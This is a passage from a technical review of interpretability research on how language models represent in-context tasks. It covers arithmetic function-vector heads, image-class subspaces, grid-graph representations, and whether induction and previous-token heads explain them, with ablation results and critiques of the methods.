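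This is much better evidence than a scatter plot in which 30 points form a neat curve. The experimenters chose $k$ themselves, so they could check what each direction encoded. They already knew from ablation that the heads mattered on normal prompts, and when they changed the directions, the model made the predicted kind of error.

The ablation of the three heads used normal prompts, but the subspace tests used function vectors in prompts with no examples. A useful further experiment would connect the two by removing only the six directions from each head on normal prompts. If those directions carry nearly all the relevant information about $k$, accuracy should fall to about 43%, and removing six random directions should reduce it much less. Even that result would not be conclusive, because interventions on subspaces can produce false positives.

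### Tracing the number back to the examples

A head's output is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, so each can be projected separately onto the six directions. Hu and colleagues did this for a prompt whose five examples each used a different $k$. The largest contributions came from the answer tokens, and each pointed most strongly in the direction of $h_k$, where $k$ is that example's answer minus its input. The six directions came from prompts with a consistent $k$, so this tests them on a different kind of prompt.

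On prompts with a consistent $k$, the signals from different examples tended to compensate for one another. The researchers measured how strongly the residual stream at each answer token pointed towards $h_k$, and computed the ten correlations between the five examples. For head 2 in layer 15, the negative correlations added up to −2.01 on average and the positive ones to 0.27. If the signals $s_i$ are rescaled to have a variance of one, the variance of their sum is

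$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{5} s_i\Big) = 5 + 2\sum_{i<j} r_{ij} = 5 + 2(-2.01 + 0.27) \approx 1.5$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between examples $i$ and $j$. Independent signals would have a variance of 5, so the total is much steadier than five independent estimates would be. Hu and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which later examples offset errors in earlier ones. This evidence is correlational. Altering the signal from one example and measuring the later signals would be a more direct test.

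### Other models and other kinds of arithmetic

The results carry over well to two smaller Llama models and poorly to Qwen-2.5-7B. The table compares normal prompts with function vectors from all the selected heads and from the best three.

| Model | Normal prompts | Selected heads | Best three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87% | 85% (33 heads) | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50% | 62% (about 30) | 60% |
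| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 75% (about 30) | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 34% (210) | 29% |

In the smaller Llama models, the function vector works better than five real examples, perhaps because averaging over 100 prompts gives a clearer signal. In Qwen, even 210 heads recover only a third of the accuracy. Only one of its best three heads shows the periodic patterns, while the other two change abruptly between the ranges 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen splits numbers into digits, whereas the Llama models represent each number below 100 as a single token.

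The three heads may also be specific to this task or this method. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) applied path patching to Llama-3-8B on a related task, where the answer in each example is one more than the true sum. The heads it identified are all in layers 21 to 31, so they include none of Hu and colleagues' three.

Some representations of numbers seem to serve several tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied a subspace of the residual stream that Llama-3.1-8B uses for both addition and cyclic concepts such as months. Within this subspace, copying the activation for "six months after August" into an addition prompt raised the probability of the answer 14, which is 6 + 8 because August is the eighth month. It is unclear whether this subspace is related to the directions in the three heads.

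### A subspace for comparing images

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, started with a subspace and then asked which heads relied on it. They gave Ministral 3 (3B), a model that accepts images and text, nine images from three classes with the made-up labels "Rud", "Baz" and "Gip". The model then had to label a tenth image.

Instead of PCA, they trained a projection $\Phi$ that reduces the model's 3,072-number vectors to 128 numbers. They applied it to the last token before each label and left the model's own weights unchanged. Let $z$ be the projected vector for the tenth image and $\mu_j$ the average projected vector for the three examples of class $j$. Training minimised

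$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big(z\cdot\mu_j - \mathbb{1}[\text{the image belongs to class } j]\big)^2$$

so that the dot product would be close to one for the right class and zero for the others. The researchers call the result the Shared Discriminative Geometry, because one projection works for classes from ten image datasets.

The projection worked best at layer 16, where it used only about ten dimensions. This figure is a participation ratio,

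$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Phi^\top\Phi$. Four equal eigenvalues would give 4, while eigenvalues of 4.5 and 0.5 would give only about 1.2.

Removing the top 15 dimensions at every token in layer 16 reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 69.5%. Removing 128 random dimensions reduced it by 1.9 points, and doubling the top 15 increased it by 3.9 points. The subspace contributes to accuracy, but about three quarters of the above-chance accuracy remained without it (chance is 33%). Removing it only from the tokens just before the labels reduced accuracy by 0.9 points, possibly because later layers can copy the information back from other tokens.

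de Senneville and colleagues then examined the heads' attention. They counted a head as correct on a task if it attended most to the examples from the right class. Removing the subspace reduced the share of heads with more than 80% accuracy from 14.77% to 1.42%. Among induction heads, the share fell from 23.29% to 1.37%. This is good evidence that many heads use the subspace to decide where to attend, although a head that fell from 81% to 79% would count as lost. The researchers give no figures for a random subspace on this measure, and they did not ablate the heads to see which ones the answers depend on.

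The fall in accuracy is unlikely to come from general damage to the model, because removing the subspace helped on some other tasks. Accuracy rose by 3 to 6.5 points in three of four tests where the model judged whether two images, or an image and a text, matched. The answer in those tasks depends on a comparison within the query, so similarity to the earlier examples can mislead the model.

The researchers found subspaces with an effective dimension of about 7 to 10 in four other models, but they ran ablations only on Ministral 3 (3B). The effective dimension also depends on the training data. For a related subspace in the image tokens, it was 9.7 with all ten datasets and 6.6 with aircraft alone. Hu and colleagues' six dimensions come from one operation, with $k$ no larger than 30, so a wider range of numbers or a different operation might require more dimensions.

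## A grid of words that appears in a model's activations

Hu and colleagues hid one number in each addition prompt, while Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in "In-Context Learning of Representations" (*ICLR*), used prompts that contained a hidden graph, a set of words with links between some of them. They asked whether a model changes its internal representation of a familiar word when the prompt gives that word a new role, as when a company names a product "strawberry", and concluded that it does. After enough text, a PCA plot of the model's activations looked like a map of the graph, although the prompt never described the graph as a whole.

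### Graph tracing

In the main version of the task, the researchers place 16 common, unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 by 4 grid. Each word's neighbours are the words directly above, below, left and right of it. A random walk starts at one word and moves at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour. The words it visits form the prompt, which can be up to 1,400 words long and might begin "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The model has to continue with a neighbour of the last word. The layout is arbitrary, so the model can't have learned it in training.

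One variant is a ring, usually of 10 words, where the prompt consists of randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring words instead of a walk. The other is a honeycomb of 30 words. Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, but Park and colleagues found similar results in four other Llama and Gemma models.

They measure performance by rule-following accuracy, the total probability that the model gives to valid next words. If the walk is at word $w_t$, and $\mathcal{N}(w_t)$ is the set of its neighbours, then

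$$\text{acc}_t = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(w_t)} p(w \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

Suppose the last word is "apple", in a corner of the grid, and its neighbours are "bird" and "house". If the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.45, "house" 0.25 and everything else 0.30, the accuracy at this step is 0.70. It would also be 0.70 if the model gave "bird" 0.70 and "house" 0, so the model can score high without giving probability to all of a word's neighbours.

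A model that had learned only which 16 words were in use would score well above zero. jackransome's blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* gives this baseline as 3/16, or 18.8%, because a word on the grid has three neighbours on average. On a random walk the baseline is slightly higher, about 19.8%, because the walk spends more time at words with more neighbours.

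### From activations to a map

The PCA procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on 16 prompts, each starting from a different word, so that every word occurs at least once.
2. Record the residual stream at the last 50 positions, usually after layer 26 of 32.
3. Average the vectors for each word, which gives 16 class means.
4. Apply PCA to the class means and plot them on the first two components.

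With a short context, the words in the plot have no clear arrangement. As the context grows, linked words move closer together, until the lines between neighbours form a recognisable grid. The ring develops in the same way. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, presumably because both are fruits, but nearly opposite each other by layer 26, as they were in the graph.

The choice of window does not seem to matter much. jackransome objects that a 50-token window contains some words more often than others and may miss some. In a single walk, the window would contain a central word about four times and a corner word about twice. He instead averaged the last four occurrences of each word, left out words that had not yet appeared, and still found the grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* also found the grid, using the last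 200 positions.

The grid in these plots is distorted, with the central words spread out and the outer words squeezed together. Park and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since the walk visits the four central words most often. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025), by two of the same researchers and a colleague, argues that the more basic cause is how attention averages over words. If a head attends to all earlier neighbours of a word, the common ones contribute more to the average, and the network behaves as if some links were stronger than others. Frequency still matters in this theory, because a link's strength is multiplied by the frequencies of both its words. On a random walk, a word's frequency is proportional to its number of neighbours, so a link between two central words has a relative weight of 4 × 4 = 16, while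 a link from a corner has a weight of 2 × 3 = 6.

### Days of the week in a new order

The words on the grid had no obvious relation to one another. Park and colleagues also tried the days of the week, which already have a strong order. Earlier research had found that language models represent the days in a circle. The researchers put the seven days on a ring in a new order, so that neighbouring days were not consecutive, and gave the model random pairs of neighbours from this ring.

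At first the model's predictions followed the ordinary order of the week. That tendency soon weakened, and with more context the model predicted the new neighbours. Yet the first two principal components at layer 21 still showed the ordinary weekly circle, while the new ring appeared in components 3 and 4. *Structured In-Context Task Representations* also reports that structure from the prompt forms in different dimensions from the prior meaning.

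Someone who looked only at the usual two-component plot would have concluded that the prompt had hardly changed the representations, even though the model's predictions had changed. The weekly circle from training still had more variance than the new ring, so it appeared in the earlier components. Later components are therefore worth checking whenever the words are already strongly related. This can be necessary even without a conflict, as in Llama-3.2-1B, where an ordinary ring appeared in components 2 and 3.

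Searching more components also makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. Seven words can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 360 chance of matching the new ring exactly. Seven class means give only three successive pairs of components to search, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The weekly circle is a more plausible source of a false positive. If the seven vectors are evenly spaced around a circle in weekly order, PCA can produce a second pair of components in which the days go round the circle twice, which puts Monday between Thursday and Friday. A new ring that linked every third day would appear in those components before the model had processed any of the prompt. Park and colleagues found some evidence against this. Neighbours on the new ring moved closer together in components 3 and 4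 as the context grew, which a fixed pattern from training would not explain. Repeating the experiment with several irregular orders would be a stronger check.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) put two new structures in conflict by arranging the same 16 words on both a grid and a ring, then mixing 100-token segments from each. When the mixture was equal, they found both structures in the activations, in orthogonal subspaces (at right angles to each other). They argue that an induction circuit would instead produce a single blend of the two. The right angles are weak evidence against such a circuit, because principal components are always at right angles. PCA could also separate a blend of two patterns into different components.

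### Dirichlet energy and distance correlation

To measure the arrangement without relying on a plot, Park and colleagues use Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the class means of neighbouring words:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the class mean of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The formula counts each link twice, which doesn't affect comparisons. Low energy means neighbours are close together.

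The four vectors from the earlier PCA example can illustrate this: apple (6, 3), bird (5, 4), milk (3, 0) and sand (2, 1). Suppose the words form a 2 by 2 grid, with "apple" and "bird" in the top row and "milk" and "sand" below them. The squared distances along the four links are 2, 18, 18 and 2, which total 40 when each link is counted once. If "bird" and "sand" swap places on the grid while the vectors stay the same, the total rises to 76, so the vectors fit the first grid much better.

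Dirichlet energy reaches its minimum, zero, when all the words have the same vector, even though such vectors contain no information about the graph. Shrinking all the vectors also lowers the energy without changing their arrangement. Park and colleagues point out that the vectors cannot have collapsed completely, because the words are distinct in the PCA plots and the model is accurate. They also repeated the analysis after subtracting the mean from the vectors and dividing by their standard deviation, which prevents a collapse from producing a low energy. The results were similar but noisier, especially for rings.

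In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) divide the energy by the sum of squared distances over *all* pairs of words. In the example, this sum is 80, so the first grid scores 0.50 and the second 0.95. Halving every vector changes neither score. For comparison, vectors unrelated to the graph would score, on average, the share of pairs that are linked, which is 4/6 ≈ 0.67 in the example and 24/120 = 0.20 for the 4 by 4 grid.

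Because the energy only covers neighbours, it doesn't directly check whether words at opposite ends of the grid are far apart. Lepori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, distance correlation. (Statisticians also use this name for a different quantity.) For every pair of words, they take the straight-line distance between the class means and the number of steps between the words on the grid, and compute the correlation between the two:

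$$D = \text{Corr}\big(\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert,\; \text{steps}(i,j)\big)$$

In the first 2 by 2 grid, linked words are 1.41 or 4.24 apart and the two diagonal pairs are 4.47 apart, which gives a correlation of about 0.56. A perfect square would have a correlation of 1. The example has low energy partly because two of its links are very short, but its correlation is well below 1 because the shape is a long, thin rectangle.

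These measures use all 4,096 dimensions, so their results can differ from what a two-dimensional plot shows. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that a ring of 16 words became clearly visible in the first two components by 1,400 tokens. However, their normalised energy rose slightly, from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828, when it should have fallen. Unrelated random vectors would score about 1.07. The ring therefore seems to account for a modest part of the variation between words, even when it dominates the plot. Kowalyshyn and colleagues describe the geometry and the accuracy as changing together, but this measure does not support that.

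### Energy falls before accuracy rises

Park and colleagues plotted energy and accuracy against context length. For the grid, the ring and the honeycomb, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. The other models followed the same order. The researchers infer that the model first learns the structure of the graph and then uses it to make valid predictions. They also hypothesise that the model implicitly minimises this energy. In support, they prove that PCA of a suitably constrained minimum-energy arrangement produces a drawing of the graph. For a 4 by 4 grid, the middle gap in this drawing is about 1.4 times as wide as the outer gaps, so part of the distortion in the plots would occur even if all the words were equally frequent.

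The order of events is consistent with this inference, but it would also occur if one process caused both changes and the energy responded sooner. Probability often lags behind the evidence for it. Suppose the logit of the valid words, relative to everything else, rises steadily from −4 to −2, 0 and 2 as the context grows. The accuracy will be 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. Most of the improvement comes late even though the evidence accumulates at a constant rate, so a representation that changed at the same constant rate would seem to change first.

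Lepori and colleagues found the same kind of geometry in three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model, although in some combinations of model and graph it appeared early and then deteriorated. Yang and colleagues agree that the energy falls but reject minimisation as the basic cause, because it does not explain why a model would reduce the energy, and because the energy never reaches zero even though a zero-energy solution is easy to find. In their theory, repeated averaging over neighbours removes the sharp differences between adjacent words and leaves the gradual ones. When they split the energy into separate patterns across the graph, the total fell from layer to layer while the energy of the two most gradual patterns rose.

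### Could the model be copying from its context?

A model could also predict neighbours by looking up an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying the word next to it. Park and colleagues call this the memorisation solution. In their baseline, the model scores 1 if the current word has already appeared and 0 if it has not. If each of the $l$ words in the context is an independent draw from $n$ equally likely words, the expected accuracy is

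$$p_{\text{seen1}} = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

The fraction $(n-1)/n$ is the probability that one draw misses the current word, and raising it to the power $l$ gives the probability that all the draws miss it. A second baseline requires the word to have appeared at least twice, so it also subtracts the probability of exactly one appearance:

$$p_{\text{seen2}} = p_{\text{seen1}} - l\cdot\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l-1}$$

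Llama's accuracy on a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25 rose slowly at first and then much faster, and neither baseline curve matched it. On honeycombs of 48 to 286 words, Llama was generally less accurate than both baselines. Park and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot explain the results.

This rules out perfect memory after one or two exposures, but a real copying circuit could be much less reliable. The table gives both baselines for a grid of 16 words, along with a hypothetical circuit that has a 4% chance of successfully using each earlier occurrence. Its accuracy is $1-(1-0.04/16)^l$.

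| Words in context | Seen once | Seen twice | Unreliable copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 13% | 2% |
| 30 | 86% | 57% | 7% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 22% |
| 300 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The blog post's reproduction reached about 90% accuracy only after about 1,000 tokens, which is far slower than either baseline but close to the last column. The 4% was chosen to fit that one figure, so the table is not evidence that Llama works this way. It does show that accuracy below the baseline is compatible with copying. Accuracy well above what copying could achieve would be much stronger evidence for knowledge of the graph.

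The shape of the accuracy curve doesn't settle the matter either. Park and colleagues plotted accuracy against the logarithm of context length and fitted two straight lines to find the transition. The invented circuit's accuracy would also rise slowly and then steeply on such a plot, so the fitted lines would show a bend there too. Park and colleagues also found that the transition comes later in larger graphs, following a power law, but the invented circuit would take longer too, in proportion to the number of words. They compare the transition to percolation, in which separate clusters suddenly join into one large cluster as links are added, but call the analogy loose because their graphs are small. The analogy fits the random pairs better than the grid, since the words visited by a single walk are always connected.

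The baseline also treats seeing a word as equivalent to seeing a useful successor, which is a particular problem for the ring. If the prompt contains the pairs "apple bird" and "milk sand" with no separator between them, "milk" follows "bird" without being its neighbour. A circuit that copied whatever came next would be wrong about half the time, unless it favoured frequent successors or kept track of where each pair began. Kapl and colleagues use a more suitable baseline in their own tests on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 grids. They count how often the current word has been followed by another word at least once or twice. They describe the resulting curves as showing when copying becomes possible, not as upper limits on what a model could learn.

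On a grid, a model can score well with an even simpler rule, which is to predict the word before the current one. The walk can always go back, so this answer is always valid, and the model would be 100% accurate from the second word onwards. Llama's slow improvement suggests that it does not rely on this rule, but the rule shows that a model can do the task without learning anything about the graph. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) avoids one-step prediction for a similar reason. Its task is to name the word two rows away, which never directly follows the current word in a walk.

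Park and colleagues also argue against memorisation by saying that copying would not explain why the representations change. The blog post disputes this because one of the two kinds of head in an induction circuit mixes neighbouring words together.

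## The grid task under head ablation

Arditi, who wrote *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, agrees with Park and colleagues that the grid appears in Llama-3.1-8B's activations but disagrees about its role. Park and colleagues infer that the model first arranges the words into a grid and then uses it to find valid next words. Arditi proposes that an induction circuit finds the valid words by copying, and that the grid is a by-product of the circuit's previous-token heads. If so, ablating either the induction heads or the previous-token heads should lower accuracy, and ablating the previous-token heads should also break up the grid.

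### Why copying always gives a valid step

The walk only moves along links, so any two consecutive words in the prompt are neighbours on the grid. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, "bird" is a correct answer whenever "apple" comes up again. Suppose a circuit predicts each word $w$ after the current word $c$ in proportion to how often $w$ has followed $c$ so far:

$$\hat p(w \mid c) = \frac{n(c,w)}{\sum_{w'} n(c,w')}$$

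where $n(c,w)$ is the number of times that $w$ has followed $c$. This count is zero for every word that is not a neighbour of $c$, so all the probability goes to valid words. The circuit would have a rule-following accuracy of 1 from the second occurrence of each word, even if it had seen only one of the word's neighbours.

The walk also contains many examples. The grid's 24 links make 48 ordered pairs, which a random walk uses equally often in the long run, so each pair occurs about 29 times in a walk of 1,400 words. The circuit does not need information about how far apart two words are or about the layout of the whole grid.

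This guarantee depends on the prompt being a walk, so it does not hold for the separate pairs in Park and colleagues' ring prompts. Arditi tested only the 4 by 4 grid.

### How the experiment worked

Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by induction score and, separately, by previous-token score. He then zeroed the top $k$ heads of one list at a time, for $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and measured accuracy on 16 walks of 1,400 words, one from each starting position. For the control, he drew four random sets of 32 heads from outside the top 32 of both lists and averaged over the sets as well as the walks.

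The two lists probably share few heads near the top, because a head's attention weights sum to one. A head that gives nearly all its attention to the previous token has little left for the token that induction would select. Function-vector heads are also unlikely to explain much of the effect. Yin and Steinhardt found that the strongest ones typically rank at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, which is below the top 3% of the model's heads that a list of 32 covers.

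The 16 walks take different routes but seem to share one arrangement of words, since jackransome describes the placement as the same as the one Park and colleagues used. The spread between walks therefore doesn't show how much the results would vary with other words or layouts. Kapl and colleagues avoided this limitation in their grid experiments by drawing a new assignment of words for each of 200 trials.

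### Accuracy after ablation

The table gives the approximate accuracy with a long context. The last column gives $R_k$, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains, using a chance level of 0.20.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Above-chance accuracy remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 100% |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | 93% |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | 57% |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | 29% |
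| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Below 57% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | 14% |

The chance level is the random-walk baseline for a model that knows only which 16 words are in use. Such a model scores $d/16$ at a word with $d$ neighbours, and the walk visits that word with a frequency of $d/48$. The grid has four corner words with two neighbours each, eight other edge words with three and four central words with four, so the expected score is

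$$\sum_i \frac{d_i}{48}\cdot\frac{d_i}{16} = \frac{4\cdot 2^2 + 8\cdot 3^2 + 4\cdot 4^2}{48\cdot 16} = \frac{152}{768} \approx 0.20$$

A model that also matched its predictions to each word's frequency would score about 0.21, so the choice of baseline makes little difference here.

Ablating just two previous-token heads did far more harm than ablating 32 random heads. Four random sets are few, but a fall to 0.30 or 0.40, against a control of 0.85, would be very surprising if the selected heads were ordinary. jackransome found a similar result in an independent replication, with an accuracy of 28% after ablating 32 "copy heads". These appear to be the previous-token heads, judging by his comparison with Arditi's figures.

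The top two previous-token heads also account for about half of the damage from ablating all 32. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, Richard Wang's ablation of the main previous-token head barely affected copying, because other heads could supply the same information. The two experiments differ in task and replacement value, but Llama-3.1-8B seems to have poorer substitutes for its top two heads.

The control still has weaknesses. The random heads came from the whole network instead of the same layers as the selected heads, and zero ablation also removes the constant part of each head's output. Choosing random heads from the same layers, using mean ablation and measuring the loss on ordinary text would show how much of the damage is specific to the task.

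### A curve that rises and a curve that flattens

Without its top induction heads, the model is less accurate but still improves as the context grows. Ablating the top previous-token heads instead makes its accuracy plateau.

The structure of an induction circuit offers a plausible explanation. Ablating 32 induction heads leaves many heads with lower induction scores in place. These can still find earlier occurrences of the current word, and a longer walk gives them more occurrences to find. But every induction head, strong or weak, relies on previous-token heads for information about which word came before each position. Ablating the previous-token heads could therefore disable even the induction heads that remain. One could test this by ablating the previous-token heads and measuring how strongly the induction heads still attend to the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current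 word.

Another possible explanation is that a previous-token head copies the previous word directly to the output, without involving induction heads. Since the previous word is always a valid answer on the grid, this copying would raise accuracy, and ablating the head would lower it. Path ablation could separate this direct effect from the effect through induction heads. A simpler test would use a graph with one-way links, where the walk cannot go straight back.

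Ablating both kinds of head together would also help show whether they act independently. Suppose the top four induction heads and the top two previous-token heads make independent contributions to the log-odds of a valid answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The log-odds are 2.2 at the unablated accuracy of 0.90 and 0.4 at the accuracy of 0.60 after ablating either group, so each group contributes about 1.8. Ablating both would leave 2.2 − 3.6 = −1.4, which is an accuracy of about 0.20. If the previous-token heads mainly provide input to those four induction heads, accuracy should stay much closer to 0.60.

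The abstract in the conference listing of *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* claims that induction circuits can fully explain the model's performance. The ablations do not support a claim that strong. With 32 induction heads ablated, the model still gives valid words about twice the probability expected by chance. The remaining induction heads may be responsible, but so may cruder knowledge. A walk on a grid alternates between two sets of eight words, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, and a model that knew only which set came next would also score about 0.40. Knowing how the model divides the remaining probability among the 16 words would help to distinguish these possibilities.

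### The grid after ablation

Arditi also repeated the PCA of class means at layer 26 after ablating 32 heads from each list. The plot still resembled the grid without the top 32 induction heads, but the words lost their apparent spatial order without the top 32 previous-token heads.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Still visible |
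| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Broken up |

The middle row shows that a visible grid is not enough for high accuracy, and that the model also needs whatever those 32 induction heads contribute. It is somewhat surprising that the grid remains without them, because induction heads also copy neighbours' identities into the current position and so might have helped to form it. The last row suggests that the previous-token heads form the grid, either directly or through later components. Arditi suggests that they do so by neighbour mixing, and shows with random vectors that this can be enough to produce a grid.

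The results in the table fit the view that the grid is a by-product, but they also fit a version of Park and colleagues' view in which previous-token heads build the grid and induction heads use it to determine where to attend. Ablating the induction heads would then lower accuracy, because the heads that use the grid are gone, but leave the grid itself intact. Ablating the previous-token heads would both destroy the grid and lower accuracy.

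Telling the two views apart requires an experiment that removes the grid but leaves the rest of the previous-token heads' output intact. Ablating whole heads can't do this because it removes both. If the grid is only a by-product, removing it alone should barely change accuracy.

Smaller ablations could still narrow the possibilities. The geometry figure shows only $k=32$, but ablating two previous-token heads was enough to bring accuracy below 0.60. If the grid were still clear at $k=2$, its disappearance could not explain most of the drop in accuracy. If the grid were already badly damaged, the two effects would be harder to separate.

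### Single activations and word pairs

A class mean averages out the differences between occurrences of a word. If previous-token heads mix in the preceding word, the vector for "math" after "plane" should differ from the vector for "math" after "egg".

To look for this difference, Arditi took the last 200 positions of a 1,400-word walk and projected each activation onto the two axes from the PCA of the class means. Each point on the plot has a fill colour for the current word and a border colour for the previous word. Points with the same fill but different borders formed separate clusters. The "plane math" points tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math", and the "egg math" points between those for "egg" and "math". The other word pairs followed the same pattern.

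With 48 ordered pairs and 200 positions, each pair has only about four points, so a numerical summary would be useful. Let $x$ be one activation, $\mu_c$ the class mean of its current word and $\mu_p$ that of its previous word. Its position along the line from the first mean to the second is

$$t = \frac{(x-\mu_c)\cdot(\mu_p-\mu_c)}{\lVert \mu_p-\mu_c\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means the activation has not moved towards the previous word, and 1 means it has moved the full distance. The class mean is the average of all the word's activations, so if the activations for "math" after "plane" lean towards "plane", those for "math" after other words must on average lean away from it. Averaging $t$ over all pairs in the full 4,096 dimensions would show whether the pattern exists outside the two plotted dimensions.

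The word-pair plot is more specific evidence of neighbour mixing than the grid, because it links each activation to the preceding word. It shows that late-layer activations contain information about both the current and preceding words, but not which heads are responsible. If the top previous-token heads are the source, ablating them should merge the clusters that share a current word.

### Fitting PCA before or after ablation

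Arditi compares the geometry by eye, and the figure has no panel for random heads. The induction-head panel partly makes up for this by showing that the grid remains after 32 important heads are ablated. But induction heads have to come after previous-token heads in the network, so ablating them may disrupt the representation less than ablating 32 random heads from the early layers.

The choice of axes is a less obvious problem. After an ablation, an experimenter can keep the intact model's axes or apply PCA again to the new class means. The original axes show what remains in the plane where the grid used to be. Refitted axes show the two directions with the most variance after the ablation, which may be unrelated to the original plane.

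A small example shows how far the two plots can diverge. Put "apple" and "bird" in the top row of a 2 by 2 grid and "milk" and "sand" below them. Give each word a vector of three numbers:

- apple: (2, 2, 1)
- bird: (2, −2, −1)
- milk: (−2, 2, −1)
- sand: (−2, −2, 1)

The first number gives the row, the second gives the column, and the third gives an unrelated difference between the words. The variances along the three directions are 4, 4 and 1, so PCA selects the first two and the plot shows a square.

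Suppose that an ablation shrinks the row and column numbers to a quarter of their size. The variances become 0.25, 0.25 and 1. Refitted PCA will use the third number as its first component, which groups "apple" with "sand" and "bird" with "milk". The second component can show only one direction of the grid, so the square disappears from the plot. A plot on the original axes would still show a perfect but smaller square.

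Another ablation might move the row and column information to two new directions without shrinking it. Refitted PCA would then show the full square, while projecting onto the original axes would put all four words at the same point.

| Effect of the ablation | Plot with original axes | Plot with refitted axes |
|---|---|---|
| Grid shrinks | Smaller square | Square lost |
| Grid moves to new directions | All words at one point | Full square |

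Arditi describes the procedure as projecting the class means "onto their first two principal components". This wording suggests, but does not confirm, that he fitted a new PCA for each condition. He has released the code, so other researchers can draw the plots with either a separate PCA for each condition or the same PCA for all of them.

The choice of axes matters much more for the broken grid, which is ambiguous, than for the grid that survives the loss of the induction heads. The surviving grid is convincing either way. With the original axes, it is still in the same plane, and with refitted axes, it is still among the largest differences between the words. If the axes were refitted for the broken grid, the grid might have shrunk and dropped to later components, like the new ring that Park and colleagues found in components 3 and 4 for the days of the week. If the axes were the original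 ones, the grid might have moved out of their plane.

Even intact runs do not all use the same plane. jackransome took the top two components from ten repeats of the grid task and compared the planes by chordal distance, which is 0 for identical planes and about 1.41 for planes at right angles. The planes were very similar when the words and their positions stayed the same, but barely aligned when he rearranged the same words. The original axes are therefore only useful for comparing runs with the same layout. Projecting held-out intact walks onto axes fitted to other intact walks would give a good baseline for the ablated runs.

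### Measures that would settle the question

Measures based on the distances between class means in all 4,096 dimensions don't require choosing axes. Normalised Dirichlet energy would show whether neighbours are still unusually close, and distance correlation would show whether words far apart on the grid are still far apart in the activations. Neither measure changes if the whole arrangement rotates into new directions or shrinks evenly.

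Another useful measure is the share of the variation between words that their rows and columns explain. Let $X$ hold the 16 centred class means as rows, and let $P$ be the matrix that projects each column of $X$ onto the words' centred row and column numbers. Then

$$S = \frac{\lVert PX\rVert^2}{\lVert X\rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. Vectors unrelated to the grid would score 2/15 on average, or about 0.13. In the example with four words, the intact vectors score 8/9 ≈ 0.89, and moving the grid to new directions leaves this unchanged. Shrinking it lowers the score to 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33, because the unrelated difference now makes up most of the variation. Reporting $\lVert PX\rVert^2$ as well would show how much of the grid remains in absolute terms.

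These scores would be most informative if reported for every value of $k$, alongside the scores after ablating random heads, drawn both from the whole network and from the same layers as the selected heads. Shuffling the words among the grid positions many times would show which scores could arise by chance. The claim that previous-token heads are specifically responsible for the grid would be much stronger if the scores fell towards chance when those heads were ablated and stayed high when random heads were ablated.

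### The limits that Arditi acknowledges

Arditi points out that neighbour mixing simplifies what the heads do. A real previous-token head multiplies the previous word's vector by $W_O W_V$ before adding it. This multiplication can keep only a small part of the vector and may transform that part substantially. The toy model also mixes only once, while the real model has many heads, feed-forward blocks and layers that keep changing the result.

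Arditi also cannot explain why the grid appears so late, when previous-token heads are active from the start of the walk. Small samples do not seem to be the reason. After 200 words, a corner word will have occurred about eight times and a central word about 17, so most words will already have followed each of their neighbours more than once. If simple mixing were the whole explanation, the grid should be nearly as clear at that point as after 1,400 words. He suggests that Yang and colleagues' theory, in which averaging builds up across both context and layers, may explain the delay better.

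His last limit is the task, because copying word pairs is enough to predict the next word on this grid. Other tasks may lead the model to learn more. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes a harder version in which the walk is still on a 4 by 4 grid, but each position produces one of four words at random. The prompt therefore draws on 64 possible words and never identifies the position directly. Even for pairs of words that had not appeared together in the prompt, the model gave higher logits to words from neighbouring positions than to those from elsewhere.

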